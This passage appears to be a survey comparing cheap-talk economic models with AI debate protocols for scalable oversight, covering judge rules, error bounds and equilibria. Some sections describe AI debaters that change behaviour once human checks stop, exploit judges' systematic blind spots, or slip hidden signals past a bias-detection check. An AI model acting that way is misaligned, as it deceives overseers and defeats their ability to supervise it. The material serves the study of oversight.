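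The judge in this model commits to a rule, but doesn't strictly need to. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the rule with three wrong verdicts is also an equilibrium if the judge is free to decide after hearing the reports. But there are other equilibria, including a natural one with seven wrong verdicts in which each debater shows the next report in his favour. By announcing the rule, the judge tells the debaters which equilibrium to play.

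### Testing who has more evidence

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a debater with a weak case may run out of evidence, but the two economists in the minimum-wage example never do. Heckett and Conitzer suppose that there have been 40 increases in the minimum wage, 32 of which support one economist and 8 the other. The politician has time to check four examples from each. Both can supply four, so the politician cannot tell from the examples alone who has more.

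The politician can find out by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to be able to satisfy it. Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into a rule:

1. For each economist, the politician marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four examples, at random.
2. A marked set beats an unmarked one.
3. For every pair of marked sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which one wins, and publishes the results.

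An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, and on average about 162 of them are marked. An economist with 8 examples can form only 70 sets, and on average 0.3 of them are marked. Even if the weaker side has a marked set, the stronger side almost certainly has one that beats it. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 0.000035, or about one in 29,000.

This works only if the stronger economist knows what his rival can submit, because he has to choose a set that beats it. If he doesn't know, the politician can publish a random ranking of all the sets and let the higher-ranked submission win. Each economist then submits his highest-ranked set. The weaker economist wins if the highest-ranked of all 36,030 available sets is one of his 70, which happens about 0.19% of the time. If each economist submitted only one example, the weaker one would win 20% of the time. Asking for four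 examples helps because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the economist with more examples.

More generally, let *r* be the number of arguments available to the side that should win, divided by the number available to the other side. If the debaters know each other's arguments, the lowest possible error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/*r*. If they don't, the random ranking guarantees an error of at most 1/(*r* + 1), and in some cases no rule can get the error below 1/(2*r*).

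In one such case, the stronger debater has every possible argument, while the weaker debater has a random selection that his opponent can't see. The weaker debater can choose an argument as though he had them all. He has the chosen argument with probability 1/*r*, and when he has it, he does as well as an equal opponent would.

When debaters don't know each other's arguments, giving the right side more arguments can make the verdict less accurate. Suppose each debater has only one rock-paper-scissors gesture available, and the side that should win always has the gesture that beats the other side's. The ordinary rules of the game then always give the right verdict. But if the side that should win can choose any gesture without seeing which one the other side has, every rule has an error of at least 1/6.

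Low error is easier to achieve than zero error. An algorithm can compute the error of any particular rule in polynomial time from a list of the possible cases and the arguments available in each. But Heckett and Conitzer proved that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to determine whether some variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each variable has a case in which the first debater should win by stating the variable's value, and each condition has a case in which the second debater should win by naming a variable that satisfies it. A rule that gives the right verdict in every case amounts to a solution to the puzzle.

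This result doesn't rule out the random rules, which are easy to generate and are rarely wrong when one side has many more arguments. Their size is a bigger obstacle. With 200 historical periods to choose from, the politician's rule is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns, in which the economists have to find their best replies. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well debaters would respond to a compressed description of such a table.

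### When revealing facts is not enough

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models AI debates in which the debaters can only reveal facts. The world is a list of features. Each debater first gives an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates by Bayes' rule after each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. Each debater is scored on how much closer his answer is to the judge's final belief than his opponent's answer is.

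If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate finds the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the worst-case error can be 1, the maximum, and the average error can be 1/2.

Suppose a judge must decide whether all ten passages of a contract are sound, and each is equally likely to be sound or unsound. All ten are sound, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater shows five sound passages, while his opponent talks about something else. The judge calculates that the other five are all sound with probability 1/32, and remains almost certain that at least one is unsound.

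The judge goes wrong here by ignoring what the opponent failed to show. Under the rule "believe unless refuted", the judge would accept that the contract is sound, because the opponent can't show an unsound passage. Kovařík and Carey recognize that their model leaves out broad claims that an opponent can challenge, which they consider critical to the success of debate.

They describe two other ways a debate can fail. If the question is whether the number of unsound passages is odd, one unseen passage can always reverse the answer. The judge's belief then stays at 1/2 or, if unsound passages are rare, swings from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other each time a debater reveals an unsound passage. A dishonest debater can also stall by pointing out an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The honest debater has to use a turn to show the fix, and enough such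 problems can fill the whole debate.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result of a debate depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from finding the truth.

The order doesn't matter when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then shows his strongest evidence, and the judge's error, which can still be large, depends on the difference between what the two sides leave out. Suppose one side has three studies that each multiply the odds of a claim by ten, and the other has ten studies that each halve them. Starting from even odds, all thirteen studies leave the claim about as likely as not. But if each side shows only two, the odds are 100 to 4, and the judge believes the claim with 96% confidence.

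### Experts who commit before they know the truth

In many of these models the judge fixes a rule in advance, but experts can also commit to one. A drug company might choose how to run a trial, and promise to publish the result, before it knows what the result will be. In *Bayesian persuasion*, an expert commits to a policy for what he will say in each state, and the decision-maker knows the policy when she hears the message.

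This doesn't make a lone expert helpful. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that knows which of several statements are true. The system wants the user to guess "true" as often as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. For a single statement that is true with probability 30%, the system's best policy is to recommend "true" whenever the statement is true and 3/7 of the time when it is false. It then recommends "true" 60% of the time and is right half of those times, which is just enough for the user to follow the advice. She guesses correctly 70% of the time, the same as if she always guessed "false".

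With many independent statements, she still gains nothing. If the statements are related, she can gain something, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score is at most 3/2 of what she could get alone. They also give an example with six statements where her score is about 1.26 times that amount.

With two experts who are each able to reveal everything, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because neither can hide anything by changing only his own policy. This is weak reassurance, since it would be true even if both wanted to deceive the decision maker, and there may be other equilibria. Yachbes and Tardos report that Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found conditions under which competing experts reveal at least as much as colluding ones would.

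### Misaligned AI models whose biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, found a condition under which every equilibrium is good for the user. They consider several AI providers, none of which has quite the user's goals. Like the experts in cheap talk, the providers care about what the user does. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*₁, …, *U*ₖ be the providers' payoffs. The assumption, called *approximate market alignment*, is that there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

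|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

This assumption means that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's goals, even if no single provider's goals are. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The assumption therefore holds with *c* = −0.15 and ε = 0.

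The providers first commit to how their models will respond, as they do when they deploy a model with fixed weights. The user sees this and decides how to question the models and what to do with the answers. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium between the providers, her average payoff is within 2ε of what she could get from a perfectly aligned model. Their simplest version assumes that such a model could tell her enough to find her best action. The proof has four steps:

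1. Any provider could switch to the policy that a perfectly aligned model would use.
2. The user would then learn her best action and take it, whichever provider had switched.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each likes the equilibrium at least as much as that outcome.
4. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs must therefore be at least as high in equilibrium. This average differs from the user's payoff by a constant and an error of at most ε, so she can be worse off by at most 2ε.

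The reasoning resembles Milgrom and Roberts' argument about rivals who can prove what they say. If the doctor were missing something important, at least one company would gain by telling her.

A treatment that nobody sponsors weakens the guarantee. If the doctor can also prescribe a generic drug, the average bonus is 0.15 for the two sponsored drugs but 0 for the generic. The best choice of *c* then leaves ε at 0.075, so the doctor could lose up to 0.15. The guarantee is weaker because, if each company expects to sell its drug to half the patients, both might prefer that she not learn that the generic is slightly better.

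Under Battaglini's theorem, a decision-maker can also learn the truth from biased experts, but the experts' biases must lie along different lines. Collina and colleagues instead require the biases to offset each other. With squared losses, a weighted average of the experts' payoffs matches the decision-maker's payoff, up to a constant, exactly when the same weighted average of their biases is zero. The table applies both conditions to biases about roads and parks.

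| Biases | Along different lines? | Can they average to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Yes | No |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | No | Yes |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) | Yes | Yes |

With only two biased experts, the conditions cannot hold together, because two biases can cancel out only if they point in opposite directions. The timing also differs, since Battaglini's experts choose what to say after they learn the state, while the AI providers commit beforehand.

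With squared losses, commitment alone would be enough, since the engineer would choose to promise in advance to tell the truth, however large his bias. Competition matters for experts who would choose to be vague even when committing in advance, such as the AI system that wants the user to guess "true".

Collina and colleagues also analyse a user who tests all the models and then relies only on the best one. Under the same assumption about the providers' goals, she does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model, even if no model could show her exactly what to do. Simulations of this game matched the theory.

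They also tested whether a mixture of models can match a person's goals better than any single model. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, they used a language model with a handwritten prompt in place of the person, and up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt in place of imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted average was substantially closer to the original than the best single system. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion surveys.

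Rephrasing a prompt produces errors in many directions, which tend to cancel out, but commercial biases may not cancel. If every provider wants users to spend more time with its product, every weighted average of the providers' goals includes that goal, and adding more providers of the same kind does not reduce ε.

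## The same dispute with and without a judge who can check

Cheap talk and debate differ in several assumptions, and one dispute can show which of them matter. A company has bought a database of 1,000 records, and the contract entitles it to a $1 refund for each defective record. The buyer and the seller both know which records are defective. An arbitrator has to set the refund, and she knows only that the right amount is between $0 and $1,000.

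Suppose first that the records are confidential, so the judge can't open any. The buyer wants a refund *b* dollars above the right one, the seller wants one *b* dollars below it, and they report separately. By Ambrus and Takahashi's test, she can learn the true total as long as their biases add up to no more than half the range, which means *b* can be at most 250. At a bias of 300, this fails when the buyer reports 520 and the seller reports 480, because any refund she awards would reward the buyer for lying if the true total is 480 or the seller for lying if it is 520.

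Now suppose that she may open one record, and that the buyer and the seller care only about winning. The halving game from the prime-counting debate settles the matter:

1. Each party names a total. If the totals agree, she accepts the figure and the parties share the prize.
2. If they differ, each party says how many defective records are in each half of the database. The two counts must add up to that party's total.
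3. The parties must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about, and they split it again.
4. After at most ten halvings, they disagree about a single record. She opens it, and whoever was right about it wins the prize. She adopts the winner's total.

Ten halvings are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An honest party can't lose, because all its counts match the record. Each party can therefore secure at least half the prize, and in equilibrium each gets exactly half. If either party sometimes named a false total, the other could get more than half by always telling the truth, so both name the true total in every equilibrium.

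Without the dispute, opening one record would help the arbitrator little. If every total is equally likely, opening a record at random reduces her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only from about 289 to about 236. She learns which record to open from the parties' disagreement. She needs nearly all of this guidance, because the total depends on every record, and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' lower bound she must therefore read at least ten bits.

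### Changing one assumption at a time

Between the two versions, the arbitrator gained a check and the parties stopped caring about the refund. The table separates these changes.

| | The parties care about the refund | The parties care only about winning |
|---|---|---|
| She can't open any record | She can learn the total if *b* is at most 250, or more if the parties randomize | The verdict can't depend on the truth |
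| She can open one record | She learns the total at any bias | She learns the total |

In the lower left cell, the parties follow the same four steps, but each wants a refund close to his own favourite. By being honest, each can make sure that the refund is right, whatever the other does. Being right costs each of them *b*², since the refund is then *b* away from what he wants. If the refund were wrong by *e*, their losses would add up to

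(*b* − *e*)² + (*b* + *e*)² = 2*b*² + 2*e*².

At least one of them would then lose more than *b*² and would do better to be honest. The refund is therefore correct in every equilibrium, no matter how large the biases are.

This works because the parties want opposite outcomes. If both wanted a larger refund, they could name the same inflated total and the arbitrator would never open a record. The four steps require that a lie by one party hurts the other, but not that either party is truthful by nature.

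### Why words alone cannot settle a contest

The upper right cell is easiest to understand with a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 400 records are defective. The buyer argues for "yes" and the seller for "no", and each wants only to win. The arbitrator may use any rule, including a random one, to turn their statements into a verdict, but she can't open a record.

Suppose the buyer wins 90% of the time when the true total is 437, but only 20% when it is 363. In a crossed debate, the buyer would argue as he does when the total is 437, and the seller would argue as he does when it is 363.

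- When the total is 363, the buyer could switch to arguing this way. In equilibrium he can't gain by switching, so he wins the crossed debate at most 20% of the time.
- When the total is 437, the seller could switch. He can't gain either, so the buyer wins the crossed debate at least 90% of the time.

The arbitrator hears the same words in both cases, so the buyer's chance of winning the crossed debate must be the same in both. It can't be both at most 20% and at least 90%. Each verdict is therefore as likely at 437 as at 363, and the same argument works for any other pair of totals.

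This follows because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, a property Kovařík and Carey also use. If the verdict depends on words alone, the buyer and the seller play the same game whatever the records contain. The value of that game is the buyer's chance of winning, so that chance can't depend on the truth. The arbitrator could do just as well by tossing a weighted coin without hearing either of them.

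The result is stronger than the one in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, which shows only that the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate is uninformative. That paper suggests that debate helped judges in some experiments because the debaters reached a better equilibrium. But no better equilibrium exists if both debaters know the answer and want only to win a yes-or-no verdict, and the judge has only their words to go on. More likely, the judges could check something, if only whether an argument made sense, or the debaters didn't play optimally.

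The judge's check ties the outcome of a debate to the truth. In Kovařík and Carey's general model, the judge performs one experiment at the end, and the winner depends on its result as well as on what the debaters said. The possibility of a check can be enough to deter lying. Kovařík and Carey leave lies about single features out of their analysis because the opponent could point them out and the judge could test and punish them. In the record dispute, too, honest parties agree at once and the arbitrator opens nothing.

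Evidence has the same effect. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study experts with exactly opposed interests, whose unsupported statements would be useless to a decision-maker. They find that when the experts supply the results of experiments instead, most such conflicts lead to full revelation in every equilibrium. If there are only two possible states, such as "more than 400" and "400 or fewer", it is enough that one of the experts cares at all about what the decision-maker learns.

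### Indifference and divided knowledge

The argument about words applies when the arbitrator decides only who won. Suppose instead that the arbitrator asks the buyer for the total, adopts his figure, and then awards the prize by tossing a coin. The buyer has no reason to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium, but so is any other way of choosing a figure.

An expert whose preferences don't depend on the state can be informative only through this kind of indifference. He must be indifferent among all the messages he sends in equilibrium, as Whitmeyer (2023) notes in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*. Such equilibria are often fragile. If the buyer cared even slightly about the money, he would say 1,000. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that with two states, some of these equilibria disappear when the expert's preferences depend slightly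 on the state. It also cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium in one class of these games survives slight uncertainty about what the expert wants.

The argument also assumes that both parties know the whole truth. Suppose each record is equally likely to be sound or defective, and the question is whether the total number of defective records is odd. The buyer, who argues for "odd", has seen only the first 500 records, and the seller has seen only the last 500. The arbitrator asks each party whether the number in his half is odd, and decides for "odd" if exactly one says yes.

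If the seller is honest, his answer is equally likely to be yes or no as far as the buyer can tell, so the buyer wins half the time whether he lies or not. The same is true of the seller. Honest answers are therefore an equilibrium, in which the verdict is always right. But a buyer with a hint about the seller's half has a reason to lie, so better-informed parties can be less useful to a judge who has only their words to go on.

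### Preferences that vary with the truth

Without a check, the arbitrator has to rely on how the experts' preferences change with the true total. With a bias of 100, the buyer wants a refund of $463 when the total is 363 and $537 when it is 437. A refund of $600 is worse for him than the right refund in the first case, but better in the second. The arbitrator can therefore use a $600 refund to deter him from lying when the total is 363, even though that is far more than he could honestly claim.

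As the biases grow, the experts' wishes depend less on the truth. At a bias of $300, the arbitrator can still learn the exact total if it is at most $400 or at least $600, because a refund of $0 or $1,000 still deters lies there. If the total is between $400 and $600, the experts can report only that it is in that range, and she awards $500 if all totals are equally likely.

At a bias of 1,000, the buyer wants at least $1,000 whatever the records contain. He always prefers the higher of two refunds, and the seller always prefers the lower. The argument about the crossed debate applies to the refund itself. If a total of 437 led to a higher refund than a total of 363, crossed reports would have to produce a refund at least as high as the higher one and no higher than the lower one, which is impossible. Unless someone randomizes, the refund must be the same for every total.

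Total opposition between the two sides is useful in a debate because each side loses if the other's lie succeeds, and so has a reason to expose it. In cheap talk, the same opposition can leave the arbitrator with no usable information, since she then can't infer anything about the records from what either expert wants.

### Missing facts and unfinished calculations

So far the arbitrator has lacked facts. Suppose instead that she has the whole database but no time to test every record. A perfectly Bayesian decision-maker with the same database would already know the total, just as such a decision-maker would need no debate to answer a question in PSPACE.

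Cheap-talk theory therefore can't describe someone who has all the data and still has to guess. The PSPACE theorem describes exactly such a judge.

The original arbitrator may open only one record, so she is short of access rather than computing power. Debate can help her too, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues' query bounds limit only how much she reads. Even a perfect reasoner could use such a debate if reading the whole question were impractical.

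Debaters also need more detailed knowledge than the experts in the cheap-talk version, who have to know only that the total is 437. A debater has to know the count in every part of the database that the dispute might reach. If the seller claims 450 and the buyer knows the total but not which records are defective, the buyer has to guess at the first split and can lose even though his answer is right. Unlimited computing power would let him work out the counts only if he had the records. Cheap-talk theory assumes that the experts have observed the state, without specifying how.

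### Rules fixed in advance

The judge in a debate follows rules fixed in advance, whereas the decision-maker in cheap talk does whatever seems best to her after hearing the reports. This freedom can hurt her, because at a bias of 300 she could get the truth if she could commit to awarding $1,600 whenever the two reports differ. Even the buyer never wants more than $1,300, so that award would always be at least $300 from his favourite refund. Telling the truth leaves him no further away than that, so he would gain nothing by lying.

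But no total between 0 and 1,000 would justify a refund of $1,600, so the experts know she would not want to pay it when the time came. Ambrus and Takahashi's test therefore allows only refunds that she would choose under some belief about the records. If the law capped refunds at $1,000, even a binding promise wouldn't help her, unless it involved a random draw.

A debate judge can keep to the rules more easily because awarding the prize is separate from acting on the answer. She loses nothing by giving the prize to the party who was right about the record. A developer who trains AI debaters can likewise write the rule for rewarding them before training begins.

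After training, however, there may be no check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that when a system trained by doubly-efficient debate is in use, the debate should continue without human judgements. People would trust Alice's output as long as Bob didn't point to a flaw. This relies on the debaters behaving as they did when people checked them. If they noticed that the checks had stopped and changed their behaviour, their debate would be only talk.

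### When the arbitrator misreads the record

Suppose the arbitrator misreads a record 5% of the time, at random. An honest party who should have won then loses 5% of the disputes that end with the arbitrator opening a record. If the arbitrator instead reads the record three times and goes with the majority, the rate falls to 0.7%, provided her mistakes are independent.

Repetition doesn't help if the judge always makes the same mistake. Suppose the true total is 437, but ten of the sound records have an unusual format that she takes for a defect. If she opened a record at random, she would misread it only 1% of the time. But the buyer can name 447 and count those ten records as defective. An honest seller disagrees with him only about those ten, so the halvings must end at one of them. The judge then misreads it and sides with the buyer, so the honest seller loses every time.

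*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization has a similar effect when AI agents do safety research, concentrating their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Such systematic errors are a realistic worry because the biases of human evaluators can produce them in methods meant to help people supervise more capable AI systems, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*.

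The theorem still holds in a narrow sense, because the dispute leads to 447, the total the arbitrator would reach by reading every record herself. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains that the protocol only has to deliver the answer that the instructions would give with real human judgements, and that a separate argument must show that this answer is safe despite random and systematic human errors.

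In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can verify any class of computations when the human oracle answers some questions wrongly. They suggest studying errors on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and errors on a randomly chosen set.

For an arbitrary set of misread records, the effect depends largely on the question. Ten misread records can change the total by at most ten, so the arbitrator would still be right that more than 400 are defective. But if every record were sound, a single misreading would lead her to conclude wrongly that at least one was defective. The robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers by definition, so a debate that faithfully reproduced the flawed judgements would still reach the right result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gets some of this protection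 by rejecting arguments that a few wrong subclaims can overturn, although its theorems still treat the human's answers as the truth.

Even then, the honest side has to argue from what the arbitrator will see. If the buyer defends "more than 400" with the true count of 437, he can lose to a seller who points the arbitrator to one of the ten misread records. To be safe, the buyer has to say 447, which he knows is false.

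Random errors are easier to deal with only if the debaters can't predict them. If the arbitrator has a 1% chance of being permanently wrong about each record, the chance that she reads all 1,000 correctly is about one in 23,000. A dishonest party therefore almost always has a misread record to exploit, and doubly-efficient debate assumes that debaters predict human judgement very well. A majority vote among five such arbitrators would get every record right about 99% of the time if their errors were independent, but the errors of people who share a bias are not.

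Zhang and colleagues include human error in their model and use a single AI system with no rival. A person questions the system and accepts its claim only if the claim passes enough checks. The guarantee requires limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. These limits have to come from the application, for instance from choosing some of the checks at random.

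Suppose the seller claims that all the records are sound, when 200 are defective. If the person misreads at most 1% of the records, a random record passes at most 81% of the time, so the claim has less than a 1% chance of passing 22 checks. A true claim would pass all 22 at least 80% of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but could also reject more true ones.

Choosing the checks at random makes a permanent blind spot a source of ordinary random error, because nobody can steer the person towards it. As with the contract, random checks would almost certainly miss a single defect that a rival could find, but a dishonest rival could find the blind spot just as easily.

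In cheap talk the arbitrator reads no records, but she can misjudge what the experts want. Suppose she believes that both biases are $200 when they are really $300. Under the rule for a bias of $200, she sets the refund at $0 whenever the buyer's figure is higher than the seller's and is at least $400. If the true total is $450, a seller with a bias of $200 wants a refund of $250, so he prefers the correct refund of $450 to a refund of $0. A seller with a bias of $300 wants a refund of $150, so he reports $449 to bring the refund down to $0, which is $450 too low even though she misjudged each bias by only $100.

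### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the basic theorem for two opposed experts reporting on one number with the PSPACE theorem for debate.

| | Cheap talk | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener lacks | A fact she can't observe | The computing time to work out the answer |
| What the informed parties know | The exact state | Everything that unlimited computing can work out |
| What they want | An action that depends on the state and their bias | To win |
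| What the listener can check | Nothing | One small step |
| How the listener reasons | Perfectly, by Bayes' rule | By a polynomial-time algorithm |
| Whether she follows fixed rules | No, she does what seems best after hearing the reports | Yes |
| How the truth affects the outcome | Through what the experts want | Through the check |
| Effect of opposed interests | Prevent full revelation if each bias is above 1/4 of the range, unless the experts randomize | Give each side a reason to expose the other's lies |
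| What she must get right | The experts' biases | The step she checks |

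## What each theorem promises, and for which behaviour

In the dispute over defective records, every equilibrium gave the right refund once the arbitrator could open a record. Battaglini's theorem about roads and parks is weaker, because it shows only that one of several equilibria is fully revealing. The table ranks the main results from weakest to strongest guarantee, according to how much each relies on the other players.

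| Promise | What has to go right | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A good equilibrium exists | Everyone settles on that equilibrium | Crawford and Sobel's intervals; full revelation by two experts, on one issue or several; the min rule |
| Every equilibrium is good | Everyone reaches some equilibrium | "Believe unless refuted" with hard evidence; AI providers whose biases cancel out |
| Honest play is a good reply to any opponent who commits first | One side adapts to the other | Prover-estimator debate; the colouring game for NEXP |
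| The honest side wins against anyone | The honest side plays well | Debate for PSPACE; doubly-efficient debate; the October 2026 protocol |

Prover-estimator debate has a stronger guarantee for Alice than for Bob. An honest Alice has one strategy that earns her a reward against every Bob, but Bob's reply to a dishonest Alice depends on her strategy. The October protocol removes this dependence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this makes training much more stable, though it reports no experiments.

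A result's place in the table depends partly on whether the decision-maker can commit to a rule. If she could commit to Battaglini's rule for roads and parks, honesty would be a dominant strategy for both experts. The result ranks lower because she is free to ignore the experts.

The ranking also leaves out how hard it is to play well. The PSPACE theorem gives one of the strongest guarantees, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build.

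### Why debaters don't have to agree on an equilibrium

Suppose an engineer advises a decision-maker, and both want her to approve a project only if it is sound, which it is half the time. "Yes" means that the project is sound in one equilibrium and unsound in another. In a third, the engineer's answer is unrelated to whether the project is sound, and she is right half the time. If he follows the first convention and she follows the second, she is always wrong, even though their interests are identical. They have to agree on an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one.

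Zero-sum debates don't have this problem. Suppose a debate had one equilibrium in which Alice won 70% of the time and another in which she won 40%. Let Alice play her strategy from the first against Bob's strategy from the second.

- Alice must win at least 70% of the time, since otherwise Bob would have gained by switching to this strategy in the 70% equilibrium.
- Alice must win at most 40% of the time, since otherwise she would have gained by switching to this strategy in the 40% equilibrium.

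They can't both be true, so all equilibria give Alice the same chance of winning. For the same reason, if Alice takes her strategy from one equilibrium and Bob takes his from another, the result is still an equilibrium, so they don't need a shared convention for choosing one.

This helps only if the value of the game depends on the truth. A debate that ends without a check also has a single value, but that value is the same whatever the facts are. In a debate that ends in a check, if Alice's claim is true, she can guarantee a win, so she wins in every equilibrium.

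The argument also requires an equilibrium to exist. Ordinary debates have one if each debater can randomize over whole strategies. In games with cross-examination, separate copies of a debater can't coordinate their random choices, so Barnes and colleagues suspect that some of these games have no equilibrium.

Finally, the debaters' interests must be exactly opposed. If Alice cares about something besides winning and Bob doesn't want the exact opposite, the game is no longer zero-sum, and different equilibria can have different payoffs.

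### Most questions or every question

Prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average across questions, while doubly-efficient debate and the October protocol provide a guarantee for each question. These per-question guarantees are still probabilistic, but the judge can repeat the debate on the same question until the risk of error is small.

If a guarantee holds only on average over questions, repeating the debate can't make it hold for each question. If Alice has found an argument about one question that Bob always handles badly, she can win every repeated debate about that question.

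In cheap talk, full revelation is exact in every state, whereas the losses in vaguer equilibria are averages, and the loss in a particular state can be much larger. With a bias of 1/20, the decision-maker's average loss in the three-interval equilibrium is 0.0159. But if the right budget is 1, she sets it at 11/15 and loses 0.071, more than four times the average. Collina and colleagues' guarantee about AI providers also limits the user's average loss across all states, rather than the loss in each one.

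### Stable arguments and small punishments

In both theories, small errors could ruin an exact result, and later work fixed this by limiting how much a small change can matter. The later debate protocols require stable arguments. In cheap talk, the min rule is continuous, so small contradictions change the policy only slightly.

The two repairs are mathematically similar. Stability limits how much the conclusion can change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly, and the min rule limits how much the policy can change when the experts' reports differ slightly.

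Stability makes lies easier to punish, because a dishonest Bob can overturn a stable conclusion only by being badly wrong about some subclaim, which Alice can point out. Continuity has the opposite effect, because the decision-maker can no longer respond to a small contradiction with a drastic change of policy.

In debate, the honest side can also do more about instability. If Alice's argument is too delicate, she can look for another one that supports the same conclusion. In cheap talk, the decision-maker usually can't change the directions of the experts' biases or the shape of the set of policies she can choose from.

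The debate gives no usable answer when no stable argument exists. The decision-maker in a cheap-talk model still has to choose a policy when no continuous rule reveals everything, so she must either accept drastic punishments or learn less.

### How an honest debater can slip in other information

After a debate about whether more than 400 records are defective, the arbitrator can rely on the answer to that question but has no guarantee about anything else she heard. In a fully revealing equilibrium, she learns that 437 records are defective and can answer any other question about the total herself.

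Holland and colleagues show how a debater can exploit the gap between a correct verdict and full information. In their example, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The bridge is unsafe, and she can win by citing only true evidence, but she picks the evidence that hints at poor maintenance.

Their model gives Alice two objectives. The *task objective* is to win the debate. The *latent objective* is some other effect of what she says. Her total payoff is

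task payoff + λ × latent payoff,

where λ is the weight she puts on the latent objective. The danger arises when many strategies win almost equally often, because she can then choose among them by their other effects.

They apply the model to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which people's answers vary. Alice states the probability that a person will give each answer, such as a 50% chance that they will find a flaw in a study. Suppose she wants to signal a hidden "yes" or "no" that has nothing to do with the verdict. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability to signal "yes" and subtracts it to signal "no".

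If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150 times the sensitivity *K*, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of what it should be. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until she has revealed nearly everything about the hidden answer. A larger Δ reveals the answer sooner but makes Bob more likely to notice the error and win.

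This particular leak seems slow. When *K* is 1, Δ can be at most about 1/2,400. Suppose people are evenly split on every step, and an observer guesses the hidden answer by counting the recorded answers. After 1,000 steps, the observer is right about 51% of the time. Reaching 98% accuracy takes nearly six million steps, or more if *K* is larger.

Choosing among correct answers can reveal much more. One of their examples fits the record dispute. Suppose 40 records are defective, 30 from one supplier and 10 from another, and Alice only has to show one defective record. If she picks one at random, it comes from the worse supplier 75% of the time, so a single honest answer is good evidence about which supplier is worse. If she picks deliberately, she can suggest that either supplier is the worse one.

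Holland and colleagues propose a further check against the small nudges, in which Bob may also object that Alice's errors over the last *N* steps lean in one direction. The judge rules against her if those errors average at least 1/(4*d*√*N*), a limit that tightens as *N* grows. They show that an honest Alice still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while an Alice who keeps nudging by 1/(*d*√*N*) or more wins at most 1/150 of the time.

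The judge has to examine 256 steps to catch a nudge of 1/2,400 when *K* is 1. If each step took as many human judgements as a disputed step does in the published protocol, the total would be about five billion judgements.

The check also detects only errors that lean one way. Alice could nudge odd-numbered steps up and even-numbered steps down for "yes", and do the reverse for "no". Her average error would stay close to zero, but an observer who knew the pattern could read the signal. Holland and colleagues accept that their check limits one way of leaking information and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

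### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

A guarantee about equilibrium is useful only if the players reach that equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who learn by repeating a game with a huge number of moves. If a debater can send any 1,000-bit message, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, too many for any algorithm to try them all.

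*Regret* measures a player's learning by how much more the player would have earned by using the best single move in every round. If both players' average regret approaches zero, their play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which neither would gain by committing to one fixed move in advance. In a zero-sum game, this equilibrium gives each player their value of the game.

Chen and colleagues assume that an AI system acts as an oracle for finding good replies. An oracle that gives the exact best reply to everything the opponent has done so far is not enough in general. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose the best reply to past play would be predictable, and an opponent could win every round. The solution is to add random noise before asking for the best reply. The total regret over *T* rounds is then at most proportional to

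√(*T* ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of possible moves. For messages of 1,000 bits, ln *N* is only 693, so an average regret of 0.01 takes about seven million rounds, leaving aside a constant factor.

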